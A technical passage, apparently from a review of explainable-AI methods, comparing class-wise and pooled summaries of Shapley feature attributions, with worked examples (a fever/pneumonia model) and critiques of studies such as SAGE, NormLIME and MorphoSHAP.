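Working within strains also made the predictions more accurate. A single six-class model classified 35% of mice correctly, averaged over five ways of splitting the data. Predicting the strain and then the defect raised this to 43%, while always guessing the largest group would achieve 22%. Given the strain, the models detected the defect with 86% accuracy in DBA2 mice and 67% in C57B6 mice, compared with 57% for always guessing the larger group. In BXD87 mice they did worse than guessing, so the researchers interpreted only the models for the other two strains.

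In a two-class model, switching to the other class reverses both the attribution and the sign $s$, so a waveform has the same class-signed value for both classes. The coefficients show which class a waveform supports, so Cano Achuri and colleagues took the waveforms with a positive coefficient for each class and listed those with the highest class-signed values. The waveforms indicating the defect were mostly brief transients or irregular rhythms. One high-frequency transient appeared about every 11 minutes in DBA2 mice with the defect and every 25 minutes in those without. Normal mice had more regular rhythms, mostly with peaks between 5 and 9 cycles per second.

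This evidence is thin. The researchers learned the waveforms from half of the mice and calculated the scores on the other half, which contained only three mice with the defect and four without in each of these strains. A waveform unrelated to the defect has a 1 in 35 chance of occurring more often in all three mice with the defect than in any of the four without, so we would expect about 34 of the 1,200 to do so by chance. When the researchers swapped the halves, none of the top waveforms for the defect in DBA2 mice occurred more often in mice with the defect. The regular rhythms of normal mice reappeared in both halves, so that finding is more credible. Each mouse's attributions also came from a model trained without that mouse, so the scores don't reflect memorised labels.

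### Supporting and opposing evidence

Averaging signed Shapley values can hide a feature that strongly supports a class for some members and opposes it for others. Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi (2026), in *MorphoSHAP*, avoid this by averaging supporting and opposing evidence separately. The method explains image classifiers in terms of shapes instead of pixels. It divides an image into nested regions, labels each by size and geometry (a small circle, for example), and computes Shapley values for the logit of one class, replacing absent shapes with grey.

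Because the labels mean the same in every image, the method can combine the results for a whole class. It first divides each attribution by the sum of the absolute attributions in its image,

$$\tilde\phi_i=\frac{\phi_i}{\sum_m|\phi_m|+\varepsilon},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. For geometry $g$, size $s$ and the set $D_c$ of images chosen for class $c$, it then calculates

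$$G_c^{+}(g,s)=\frac{1}{|D_c|}\sum_{x\in D_c}\;\sum_{i:\,g_i=g,\,s_i=s}\max(\tilde\phi_i,0),$$

$$G_c^{-}(g,s)=\frac{1}{|D_c|}\sum_{x\in D_c}\;\sum_{i:\,g_i=g,\,s_i=s}\max(-\tilde\phi_i,0).$$

$G_c^{+}$ is the average supporting evidence, and $G_c^{-}$ is the average opposing evidence. Their difference is the signed average, and their sum is the average total of absolute values.

The same separation works for ordinary features. Without the rescaling, $x_1$ in the three-class example has a supporting average of 0.065 and an opposing average of 0.035 over the members of A. Their difference is the signed average, 0.03, and their sum is the mean absolute attribution, 0.10. Reporting the supporting and opposing averages shows that $x_1$ pushes the model's output away from A for about a third of the members, which the signed average alone doesn't show.

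Dividing by the image's total gives every image equal weight, so a few images with very large logits can't dominate the average. But it also discards the strength of the evidence, so an image counts just as much as another whose attributions are all a hundred times larger.

The two averages also don't fully align with classification, because they cover only the images chosen for one class. A shape could support "clock" just as strongly in photos of monitors as in photos of clocks. Computing the same averages for images outside the class would reveal this. The comparison is particularly important with the grey reference, since attributions measured from it needn't average zero over the data. Centring the logits first is also safer, because adding the same function to every logit can turn supporting evidence into opposing evidence.

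Prabhakaran and colleagues mainly tested their explanations of single images. One test restores the parts of an image in order of importance and measures how quickly the probability of the predicted class rises. A score of 1 would mean that the probability is at its maximum from the start. MorphoSHAP did best on four of five data sets, and on satellite images it scored 0.885 while the next best method scored 0.683. This test favours methods that use large, meaningful units, since MorphoSHAP restores whole shapes at a time. In a separate study, 43 people chose MorphoSHAP's heatmaps as the best explanation 60.1% of the time. They correctly guessed the class from the highlighted part of an image 89.7% of the time, slightly less often than with Grad-CAM (91.7%).

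The class-level results are much weaker. They cover only supporting evidence, and the paper gives contradictory figures. According to the text, rectangles make up 46.2% of the main supporting shapes for street signs and 34.3% for wall clocks, but the table gives 10.0% and 26.0%. Separating the two kinds of evidence is still a good idea, but these results don't show how well it works for whole classes.

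### Explaining the loss instead of the output

A more direct way to tie importance to performance is to make performance the payoff of the game. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, do this with SAGE (Shapley additive global importance). The payoff for a set of features $S$ is the reduction in the average loss compared with predicting the average output for everyone:

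$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(f_\varnothing,Y)\bigr]-\mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(f_S(X_S),Y)\bigr].$$

Here $Y$ is the true class, $f_S(X_S)$ contains the expected class probabilities when only the features in $S$ are present, and $\ell$ is a loss such as squared error or log loss (minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true class). A feature's Shapley value is positive if the feature improves the predictions on average and negative if it makes them worse.

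For squared error, there is a simple link to the class-signed value. Suppose the model is additive and its features are independent. Let $y_k$ be 1 for members of class $k$ and 0 for the rest. If adding feature $j$ changes the prediction for class $k$ from $m$ to $m+\phi_{jk}$, the squared error falls by

$$(y_k-m)^2-(y_k-m-\phi_{jk})^2=2\phi_{jk}(y_k-m)-\phi_{jk}^2 .$$

The attribution averages zero and is independent of $m$, so the average of $2\phi_{jk}(y_k-m)$ is twice the covariance between $\phi_{jk}$ and $y_k$. That is exactly $\sigma_{jk}$, because $s_k=2y_k-1$. Adding up the classes gives

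$$\text{SAGE value of }j=\sum_k\Bigl(\sigma_{jk}-\mathbb{E}\bigl[\phi_{jk}^2\bigr]\Bigr).$$

The first term rewards attributions in the right direction, and the second penalises large ones. For $x_1$ and $x_2$, this gives the reductions in squared error found earlier, 0.02 and 0.0216. For the useless feature $w$, it gives $2\times(0-0.0225)=-0.045$. The three values add up to −0.0034, so this model is slightly worse than predicting the average probabilities for every instance. The class-signed value of $w$ is zero because its attributions favour neither the right nor the wrong direction on average, but they still add noise that makes the predictions worse.

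The method that Hué and colleagues applied to car loans removes features differently. It averages the performance over random values of the absent features, while SAGE averages the predictions first and then computes the loss. With random replacement, $w$ is just as noisy when absent as when present, so the penalty disappears. For squared error and a linear model with uncorrelated features, their score for the output of class $k$ is exactly the class-signed value. (They derive it for $R^2$, which also divides by the variance of the label.)

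Some loss-based scores don't use labels. Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, measures how far the model's expected output with some features missing is from its output with all of them. The score is never negative and can't show whether a feature helps. For a linear model with independent features, it equals the mean squared attribution. For class A, this is 0.0225 for $w$ and 0.01 for $x_1$, so the useless feature $w$ would again rank first. The method's main contribution is a confidence interval for each score. In simulations with 500 observations, its 95% intervals contained the true value 91–96% of the time.

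Covert and colleagues tested SAGE on five data sets, including one with four subtypes of breast cancer and one with ten handwritten digits. They retrained models on thousands of random subsets of features and checked whether subsets with a higher total importance gave better models. The correlation between total importance and model performance was highest or nearly highest for SAGE on every data set. On the cancer data, for example, it was 0.861, compared with 0.872 for scoring each gene by how well it alone predicts the subtype. They didn't compare SAGE with mean absolute attributions, so the experiment doesn't measure how much using the labels helps.

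Another of their tests used a model of bank customers and shifted the month codes by one in the test data. The SAGE value of the month feature dropped sharply, which identified the source of the model's lower accuracy. The feature's mean absolute attribution might not fall in such a case, because wrongly coded months can still move the predictions just as much.

### Splitting the loss by true class

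A single SAGE value per feature pools the classes, but in a principled way. Covert and colleagues show that it is the average of Shapley values computed for individual instances, each with its own loss as the payoff. Let $\psi_j(X,Y)$ be the value for one instance. Grouping the instances by true class gives

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\psi_j(X,Y)\bigr]=\sum_{c}\pi_c\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\psi_j(X,Y)\mid Y=c\bigr],$$

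where $\pi_c$ is the frequency of class $c$. The overall value is therefore the frequency-weighted sum of the values within each class. The weights aren't an arbitrary choice, since the average loss weights the classes in the same way. Someone who cares more about missing a rare disease can use a loss that counts those errors more heavily, and the weights change accordingly.

But a positive total can still hide harm to one class. Consider an invented model that uses only whether a patient has a fever to choose between a cold, an allergy and pneumonia. Half of the patients have a fever. The model gives these probabilities:

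| Patient | Cold | Allergy | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fever | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| No fever | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

The averages match the true frequencies of the three conditions. In reality, however, 80% of the patients with pneumonia have a fever, so the model is wrong to treat fever as evidence against pneumonia. With log loss, the contribution of fever for one patient is the logarithm of the probability given to the true condition divided by its average. For a pneumonia patient with a fever this is $\log(0.05/0.10)=-0.693$, and without a fever it is $\log(0.15/0.10)=0.405$. The average over pneumonia patients is $0.8\times(-0.693)+0.2\times0.405=-0.473$. The same calculation for the other conditions gives:

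| True condition | Share of patients | Share with a fever | Reduction in log loss | Reduction × share of patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 60% | 65% | +0.045 | +0.027 |
| Allergy | 30% | 10% | +0.296 | +0.089 |
| Pneumonia | 10% | 80% | −0.473 | −0.047 |
| All patients | 100% | 50% | | +0.068 |

Fever has an overall value of +0.068, which makes it look useful. Most of that value comes from recognising allergies, and the feature makes the model much worse at recognising the most dangerous condition.

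With log loss, a clearly negative value within a class is a sign that the model itself is flawed. If the model's probabilities are correct and we remove features conditionally, adding feature $j$ for a member of class $c$ contributes

$$\log\frac{p(c\mid x_S,x_j)}{p(c\mid x_S)}=\log\frac{p(x_j\mid x_S,c)}{p(x_j\mid x_S)}$$

by Bayes' rule. The average of the right-hand side over the members of the class is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative. So no feature can harm any class on average. This guarantee doesn't extend to marginal Shapley values with correlated features, which the SAGE sampling algorithm uses in practice.

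It does not hold for squared error either. Suppose 10 of 100 patients have a disease, and a symptom occurs in five of them and in five healthy patients. A correct model that uses the symptom gives a probability of 0.5 to patients who have it and 0.056 to the others. Without the symptom, the model gives every patient 0.1. Using the symptom raises the healthy patients' average squared error from 0.010 to 0.017, because the probability for five of them rises to 0.5, but lowers their average log loss from 0.105 to 0.092. A negative value for squared error may therefore reflect a reasonable trade-off between classes rather than a mistake.

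Splitting by class takes almost no extra computation. The SAGE algorithm repeatedly draws a random instance and a random order of the features, then records how the loss changes as it adds each feature. The split only requires keeping a separate total for each true class, although a rare class will need more draws for a precise estimate. Sampling this way took 100 to 10,000 times fewer model evaluations than explaining every instance separately. For boosted trees and squared loss, the package *qshap* (2026) returns a value for each observation, which is positive where the feature improves the fit. One could also average these values by class.

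### How the scores differ

The fever example shows how much the scores for one feature can differ. The class outputs here are probabilities, and the supporting and opposing averages cover the true members of each class, without rescaling.

| Score of fever | Cold | Allergy | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute attribution | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Class-signed value | 0.072 | 0.072 | −0.006 |
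| Supporting average | 0.13 | 0.135 | 0.01 |
| Opposing average | 0.07 | 0.015 | 0.04 |
| Reduction in log loss | 0.045 | 0.296 | −0.473 |

The mean absolute attribution does not indicate a problem with pneumonia. The class-signed value has the right sign but is so small that a reader might overlook it. Dividing it by $2\pi_k(1-\pi_k)$ gives −0.033, compared with 0.15 for colds. The opposing average is easier to notice because it is four times the supporting one. The harm looks most serious in the loss, because halving an already low probability raises a logarithmic loss substantially.

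More generally, the scores compare as follows:

| Score | Sign | Unit | Effect of class imbalance | Needs true labels? | When the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute attribution | Never negative | That of the class output | Small for rare classes if the outputs are probabilities | No | Counts misleading attributions as importance |
| Class-signed value | Negative if the feature misleads on balance | That of the class output | Small for rare classes unless rescaled | Yes | Detects a wrong direction but not exaggeration |
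| Supporting and opposing averages | Two numbers, neither negative | That of the class output, or a share of the total after rescaling | Class frequency isn't a factor | Only to group by true class | Opposing evidence grows if the groups use true classes |
| Loss within one class | Negative if the feature increases the loss | That of the loss | Log loss allows larger values for rare classes | Yes | Detects a wrong direction and exaggeration |
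| Loss over all classes | Negative if the feature increases the average loss | That of the loss | Weights classes by frequency | Yes | Gains for one class can hide harm to another |

Log loss also treats rare classes better than absolute pooling does, even after weighting by frequency. In an earlier example, absolute pooling ranked a perfect test for a disease affecting 1% of patients just below a feature that moved two percentage points of probability between two common diagnoses. Suppose those two diagnoses share the remaining 99% of patients equally and the model's probabilities are correct. On its own, the test reduces average log loss by 0.056, while the other feature reduces it by only 0.0008, because a large, correct change for one patient reduces log loss much more than many small changes with the same total.

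Scores that use labels also depend on how accurate the labels are. If we replace a random tenth of the labels with ones drawn from the class frequencies, every covariance with $s_k$ shrinks by a tenth on average, so the ranking of features by class-signed value stays the same within each class. A ranking by squared error can change, because the reward for the right direction shrinks but the penalty for large attributions doesn't. In an additive model with independent features, an attribution of the correct size for clean labels then appears slightly too large.

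## What experiments show about class-wise summaries

The case for class-wise summaries has so far rested on algebra and small examples. A direct test would rank a classifier's features by class-wise and by cross-class summaries, keep the same number of features from each ranking, retrain the model on each set, and compare how well the retrained models recognise each class, especially the rare ones. Very few published experiments come close, and there seems to be no controlled version with Shapley values.

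Some studies that appear relevant do not test whether to aggregate within each class or across classes. Lemaire and Clérot's naive Bayes experiment did not use pooled values for any of its distances. The mouse EEG study ranked its waveforms in two-class models, where pooling doesn't change the ranking. Kraev and colleagues designed a rule for several classes but tried it on a two-class problem. The X-ray rankings by Kumaran and colleagues are illustrations, not tests.

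Other feature-ranking experiments combine scores across classes from the start. *Bayesian and Classical Feature Ranking for Interpretable BLDC Fault Diagnosis* (2026) compares ways to rank features for diagnosing faults in brushless electric motors. Its Bayesian methods score each feature one-vs-rest and then average the scores over the classes. The averaged scores can be used to compare ranking methods, but not to compare a single ranking for all faults with a separate ranking for each fault.

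### The closest direct comparison

*Understanding the classes better with class-specific and rule-specific feature selection* (2022) compares the two approaches, though without Shapley values. Its first experiment uses synthetic data with three classes and six features. The features $x_1$ and $x_2$ together separate class 1 from the rest, $x_3$ and $x_4$ separate class 2, and $x_5$ and $x_6$ separate class 3. The classifier has one fuzzy rule per class. A fuzzy rule is an if-then rule whose conditions can be partly true.

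Accuracy was 98.7% in every run when each class had its own selected features. When all classes had to share one selection, the method kept $x_3$ and $x_6$, and accuracy was 34.7%, about the same as guessing.

The gap is less impressive than it looks because the class-specific rules use all six features between them, while the global selection uses two. The researchers mention this objection. The global selection was also poor because it took one feature from each of two pairs, leaving no complete pair. With $x_1$ and $x_2$, a classifier could have identified class 1 and guessed at random between the other two, for an accuracy of about 67%. With two complete pairs, it could have identified two classes directly and the third by elimination, so four well-chosen features would have been nearly as good as six.

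Selecting one set of features for all classes can fail badly when the classes depend on different features, but the experiment doesn't show how much selecting features separately for each class helps when both methods can use the same number of features.

### NormLIME

NormLIME, an early method for class-level explanations, has been tested more extensively. In *NormLime*, Ahern, Noack and colleagues (2020) combine many of LIME's local linear models, each of which explains a single prediction, into a global explanation. In problems with several classes, they write, "class-relevant information becomes muddled together", so they combine only the local models around inputs that the classifier assigns to the same class.

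If $w_i$ is the weight of feature $i$ in a local model, the score of the feature for class $y$ is

$$S_y(i)=\frac{1}{|E_y(i)|}\sum_{w\in E_y(i)}\frac{|w_i|}{\sum_m |w_m|}\,|w_i|,$$

where $E_y(i)$ contains the local models for class $y$ that use feature $i$ at all. The fraction is the feature's share of the total weight in that model. Suppose a local model has just two weights, 0.6 and 0.2. The first feature gets $0.75\times0.6=0.45$ and the second gets $0.25\times0.2=0.05$, so a threefold difference in weight becomes a ninefold difference in score. The average also skips local models that don't use the feature. This protects a feature that matters for only a few members of a class, but it means that a feature with a large weight in a single local model can rank first.

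Ahern and colleagues tested the class-specific scores in a survey. They trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, which it did with 99.04% accuracy, and produced a map of the important pixels for each digit with four methods. People with graduate degrees, recruited online, saw the four maps for a digit side by side and chose the one that best highlighted what distinguishes it from the other nine. The 83 people who passed the attention checks cast 1,660 votes:

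| Method | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| NormLIME | 939 | 56.6% |
| LIME | 438 | 26.4% |
| VarGrad | 151 | 9.1% |
| SmoothGrad | 132 | 8.0% |

VarGrad and SmoothGrad both compute gradients for many slightly altered copies of an image. SmoothGrad averages the squared gradients, and VarGrad measures how much the gradients vary. The preference for NormLIME in the survey is far too strong to be due to chance. However, all four maps were specific to one digit, so the survey compared methods of making class-wise maps but did not compare class-wise maps with pooled ones. It also measured which pixels people find distinctive, and a network may rely on different pixels.

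The second test removed the least important features, retrained the network and measured the increase in error. A good ranking should allow many removals at little cost. Ahern and colleagues ran the test on the pixels and on the outputs of the network's second convolutional layer, averaging over five runs:

| Features removed | Added error with NormLIME | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of pixels | None | SHAP, also none |
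| 80% of convolutional features | None | LIME, 0.3 percentage points |
| 90% of convolutional features | 0.45 percentage points | LIME, 0.6 percentage points |

Accuracy rose from 99.06% to 99.31% when 30% of the convolutional features were removed. SHAP and LIME did better than NormLIME once 60% or more of the pixels were removed. But this test used one ranking for all ten digits and measured overall error, so it concerns the global version of NormLIME. The survey is the only evidence for the class-specific version.

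### Removal tests treat classes differently

One could apply a removal test to class-wise summaries by running it once per class. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) found in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* that the results of such tests are hard to compare between classes, even in very simple problems.

Baer and colleagues created eight data sets with two equally common classes. Each instance is a series of 150 random values with a pattern added at a random position. The pattern is a level shift, a pulse, a sine wave or a rising trend, and it has the same shape in both classes. Only its height or length differs. Class 1 always has the higher pattern (2 instead of 1) or the longer one (60 time steps instead of 30). They trained two kinds of neural network on each data set, explained the predictions with three attribution methods (gradients,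 integrated gradients and occlusion), and scored the explanations in two ways.

- The location score measures how well the highest attributions pick out the time steps that contain the pattern. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for chance.
- The removal score compares two ways of overwriting time steps, starting with the highest attributions or with the lowest. It is the average difference in the predicted probability, so it is positive if overwriting the supposedly important steps does more damage.

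The location score was higher for class 1 in seven of the eight data sets, while the removal score was higher for class 0 in six. For single instances, the rank correlation between the two scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.29 across data sets and classes.

An average over the classes can hide a failure in one of them. In the data set with sine waves of different heights, integrated gradients for one of the networks had a removal score of 0.778 for class 0 and −0.067 for class 1 when zeros replaced the original values. The average of the two is 0.36, and it would be 0.69 if class 0 made up 90% of the data. However, the same explanations had a better location score for class 1 (0.262) than for class 0 (0.170).

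Neither score shows conclusively which class has the better explanations. The location score assumes that the network uses the whole pattern, but a network may need only part of it. Baer and colleagues suspect this happened with the level shifts, where the attributions seemed to focus on the points of change. The removal score measures how sensitive the network is to altered series, which is usually not what people want to know.

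The study covers only two classes and one pattern per series, but it gives a reason not to compare one class's removal scores with another's. It is safer to compare how the pooled and class-wise rankings score for the same class.

### What an average hides within one class output

Separating the classes doesn't remove the information lost by averaging over instances. Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021), in *Summarize with Caution*, studied this loss in two models with a single output each. One predicts whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year, and the other predicts the risk of death. They ranked the features by four statistics of their SHAP values:

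| Statistic | What it brings out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute attribution | Average influence | Capital gains rank third for income |
| Range | A large influence on at least a few people | Capital losses rise from eighth place to second |
| Range from the 5th to the 95th percentile | A large influence on a sizeable group | White blood cell count ranks high for mortality, but red blood cell count doesn't |
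| Frequency in the top three | How often the feature is among a person's three strongest | 20% of people for capital gains, 34% for hours worked |

Capital gains have a much higher mean absolute attribution than hours worked (0.73 compared with 0.43), although hours worked are among the top three features for more people. A few very large attributions account for the higher mean.

Okeson and colleagues also interviewed ten developers who used interpretability tools, and all ten relied on the ranking by mean absolute value somewhere in their work. In a second round, seven of them saw this ranking alone and then all four rankings together. Five used disagreements between the rankings to look for problems or unexpected behaviour. One noticed a group of patients with a diastolic blood pressure below 20, which is probably a data error. The participants became less certain that they understood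 the model, which the researchers considered an improvement. But everyone saw the rankings in the same order, and the study didn't measure whether anyone's understanding became more accurate.

Participants worried most about time, which would be a bigger problem with many classes. Ten classes already mean ten rankings, and four statistics for each would make forty.

### Rebuilding the model from its explanation

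A recent way to test an explanation is to measure how well it alone predicts the model's output. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, turn SHAP values into such a predictor. For each feature, they divide the training instances into 20 groups by the feature's value, average the attributions in each group, and join the averages into a curve. They predict the output for a new instance by reading each feature's curve at the instance's value for that feature, then adding the results and a constant.

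Across 13 real data sets, the predictor built from SHAP values reached an $R^2$ of 0.798 against the model's own outputs, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than a constant. $R^2$ was 0.702 for partial dependence, which averages the model's output at each value of one feature, and 0.540 for LIME. Shuffling the values along each SHAP curve reduced $R^2$ to −0.416, so the test is sensitive to the content of an explanation. SHAP's lead depends on correlated features. On synthetic data with independent features, its $R^2$ was 0.005 lower than that of partial dependence.

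All eight classification data sets have two classes, so the study provides no evidence about pooling. But its method extends naturally to more classes, with one curve for each feature and class output. In the three-class example, the class-wise attributions reproduce all three probabilities exactly, so $R^2$ is 1. The pooled values are the same for every instance, so their curves are flat and $R^2$ is 0. A pooled ranking might still select useful features, but this test doesn't measure that.

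Selbæk and Hammer also tested six measures of explanation quality by damaging explanations and checking how often each measure gave the intact version a better score. Faithfulness correlation, which compares the attributions of a set of features with the change in output when those features are replaced, did so 98.0% of the time, and their own measure 96.7%. Infidelity, another established measure, scored the intact version better than a shuffled one only 34.7% of the time. Two measures that give better scores to explanations concentrated on a few features favoured the intact version 32.4% and 34.6% of the time over all kinds of damage. A class-wise ranking often looks more concentrated than a pooled one, and these results are a reason not to count that in its favour.

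### How noisy is the summary of a rare class?

A rare class has few instances to average over. If attributions vary equally within every class, an average over 10 instances has a standard error ten times as large as an average over 1,000. Model training and the choice of background data also add noise, even when a class has many instances.

Changing only the training seed can change a global ranking considerably. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) compares SHAP rankings of 47 features between all 190 pairs of training seeds. It measures the overlap between two top-five lists as the number of shared features divided by the number that appear in either list. The average overlap was 0.80 for boosted trees, 0.76 for random forests and 0.38 for a neural network, where 0.38 corresponds to sharing two or three of the five features. The models' accuracies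 differed by less than four percentage points.

The background data can matter just as much. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, explained the same predictions of the same trained model five times, each time with a new random sample of 100 background instances. These are the results for a neural network designed for tables:

| Data set | Instances explained | Pairs of runs with a different top feature | Instances whose top feature changed in any of the five runs |
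|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 198 | 4.4% | 8.1% |
| Diabetes | 79 | 5.9% | 11.4% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 9,000 | 42.9% | 67.7% |

On the Give Me Some Credit data set, the top three features differed between runs in 49% of comparisons with 100 background instances and in 19% with 1,600. Several features have similar attributions, so small changes reorder them. The data set is also imbalanced, with 6.7% of borrowers becoming seriously delinquent, but the study doesn't show that the imbalance causes the instability. Confident predictions weren't reliably more stable than uncertain ones.

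Replacing the random sample with 100 typical instances found by clustering made the explanations much more stable across runs, but not more accurate. On the credit data, the top three features in 78–90% of these explanations differed from those obtained with the full training data as background.

The experiment concerns single instances. Averaging over a class removes some of the noise, but not the part that all instances share. In a linear model, the attribution is $w_{jk}(x_j-m_j)$, where $m_j$ is the average of feature $j$ in the background sample. If the feature has a standard deviation of 1, then with 100 background instances $m_j$ is typically off by about 0.1. This shifts the signed average for every class by about $0.1\,w_{jk}$, however many members the class has. Subtracting the average for non-members from the average for members cancels $m_j$, which is another reason to report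 that difference for a rare class.

A small random background may also leave the class out. If a class makes up 1% of the data, 37% of samples of 100 instances contain none of its members.

### Balancing the background

One response is to give rare classes a larger share of the background. Liu, Ning and colleagues (2022), in *Balanced background and explanation data are needed in explaining deep learning models*, tried this on a model with two classes that predicts whether intensive-care patients die in hospital. The data cover 44,918 patients, of whom 8.8% died, and 21 variables. Liu and colleagues computed SHAP values with deaths making up either 8.8% or 50% of both the background data and the patients to explain. They then trained new networks on the top variables from each ranking and compared their AUC on test data:

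| Variables kept | AUC, original proportions | AUC, balanced |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.733 | 0.747 |
| 5 | 0.772 | 0.775 |
| 7 | 0.793 | 0.800 |
| 9 | 0.812 | 0.812 |
| 20 | 0.830 | 0.830 |

With three variables, balancing the background alone gave the same gain as balancing both. The gains were small; for comparison, the 95% interval for the full model's AUC ran from 0.814 to 0.841. The study explained only one trained network.

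Liu and colleagues also marked 14 points in the SHAP plots that didn't fit a variable's general trend. Eleven disappeared when they balanced the background data, and two more when they balanced the set of patients being explained. They regard many of these points as errors caused by imbalance. But with a balanced background, SHAP values describe how a patient differs from a group in which half die, rather than from the average patient. Some of the odd points may have been correct for the original comparison.

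The experiment shows that the background data can affect which features a ranking selects, so a comparison of pooled and class-wise rankings should use the same background for both. It can't show whether to pool Shapley values across classes, because it has only two classes.

Another remedy is to give less weight to unreliable explanations. *Global explainability in aligned image modalities* (2021) averages heatmaps across images in which the same position always shows the same kind of content. The map for each label uses only images that have that label, and each heatmap is multiplied by the label's predicted probability because heatmaps for labels with low predicted probability are very noisy. The maps of all labels are then averaged with equal weight, so that common labels don't dominate rare ones.

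The equal average doesn't fully achieve this. Each label's map is a sum divided by the number of images, not by the total of the probabilities, so a label with an average predicted probability of 0.3 tends to get a fainter map than one with 0.9. Models often predict rare labels with less confidence. Dividing by that total would correct the imbalance, although the map would still mostly describe the easy cases.

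### A decisive comparison

A fair test needs equal feature budgets, which can be set per class or for the whole classifier. Suppose each class in the three-class example has its own one-vs-rest detector, and each detector may use one feature. The pooled ranking assigns $x_2$ to all three, which reduces the squared error, summed over the classes, by 0.0216. The class-wise rankings assign $x_1$ to A and B and $x_2$ to C, for a reduction of $0.01+0.01+0.0144=0.0344$. The class-wise reduction is larger, but the detectors use two features between them. If a single classifier may use only one feature in total, the choice is between $x_1$, which gives more correct guesses, and $x_2$, which gives a lower squared error. An experiment should therefore report results under both budgets.

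It could proceed as follows:

1. Generate data with about ten classes whose true probabilities are known. Include features that identify a single class, features that separate only one pair, features that affect every class, and useless features correlated with useful ones.
2. Vary the frequency of one class from 10% down to 0.1%. Keep the number of its members in the test data fixed, so that a noisy test doesn't look like a poor ranking.
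3. Train a model, compute one attribution table, and derive every ranking from it. Besides the pooled and class-wise rankings, include a pooled one that first divides each class's attributions by their total. If this ranking does as well as the class-wise ones, the problem with pooling is the small weight of rare classes and not the use of a single list.
4. Select features at equal budgets. For a shared classifier, merge the class-wise lists by taking one new feature from each in turn until the budget runs out.
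5. Retrain with the selected features. Report the log loss and F1 for each class on held-out data, and how many of the class's known features each ranking found. A random ranking and the true one provide the limits.
6. Repeat everything with new data, training seeds and background samples. Count each generated data set as one observation, because repeated runs on the same data aren't independent. Selbæk and Hammer count each of their real data sets once for the same reason.

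Separate detectors should benefit from class-wise rankings when the classes depend on different features, and the benefit should grow as a class becomes rarer, until it has too few members for a stable ranking. A pooled ranking could then do better even for the rare class, if that class shares features with common ones. For a shared classifier judged by overall accuracy, the pooled ranking might do better however rare the class is, because a class that makes up 0.1% of the data hardly affects overall accuracy. The case for class-wise rankings would weaken most if a pooled ranking recovered a rare class's own features just as often as they do.
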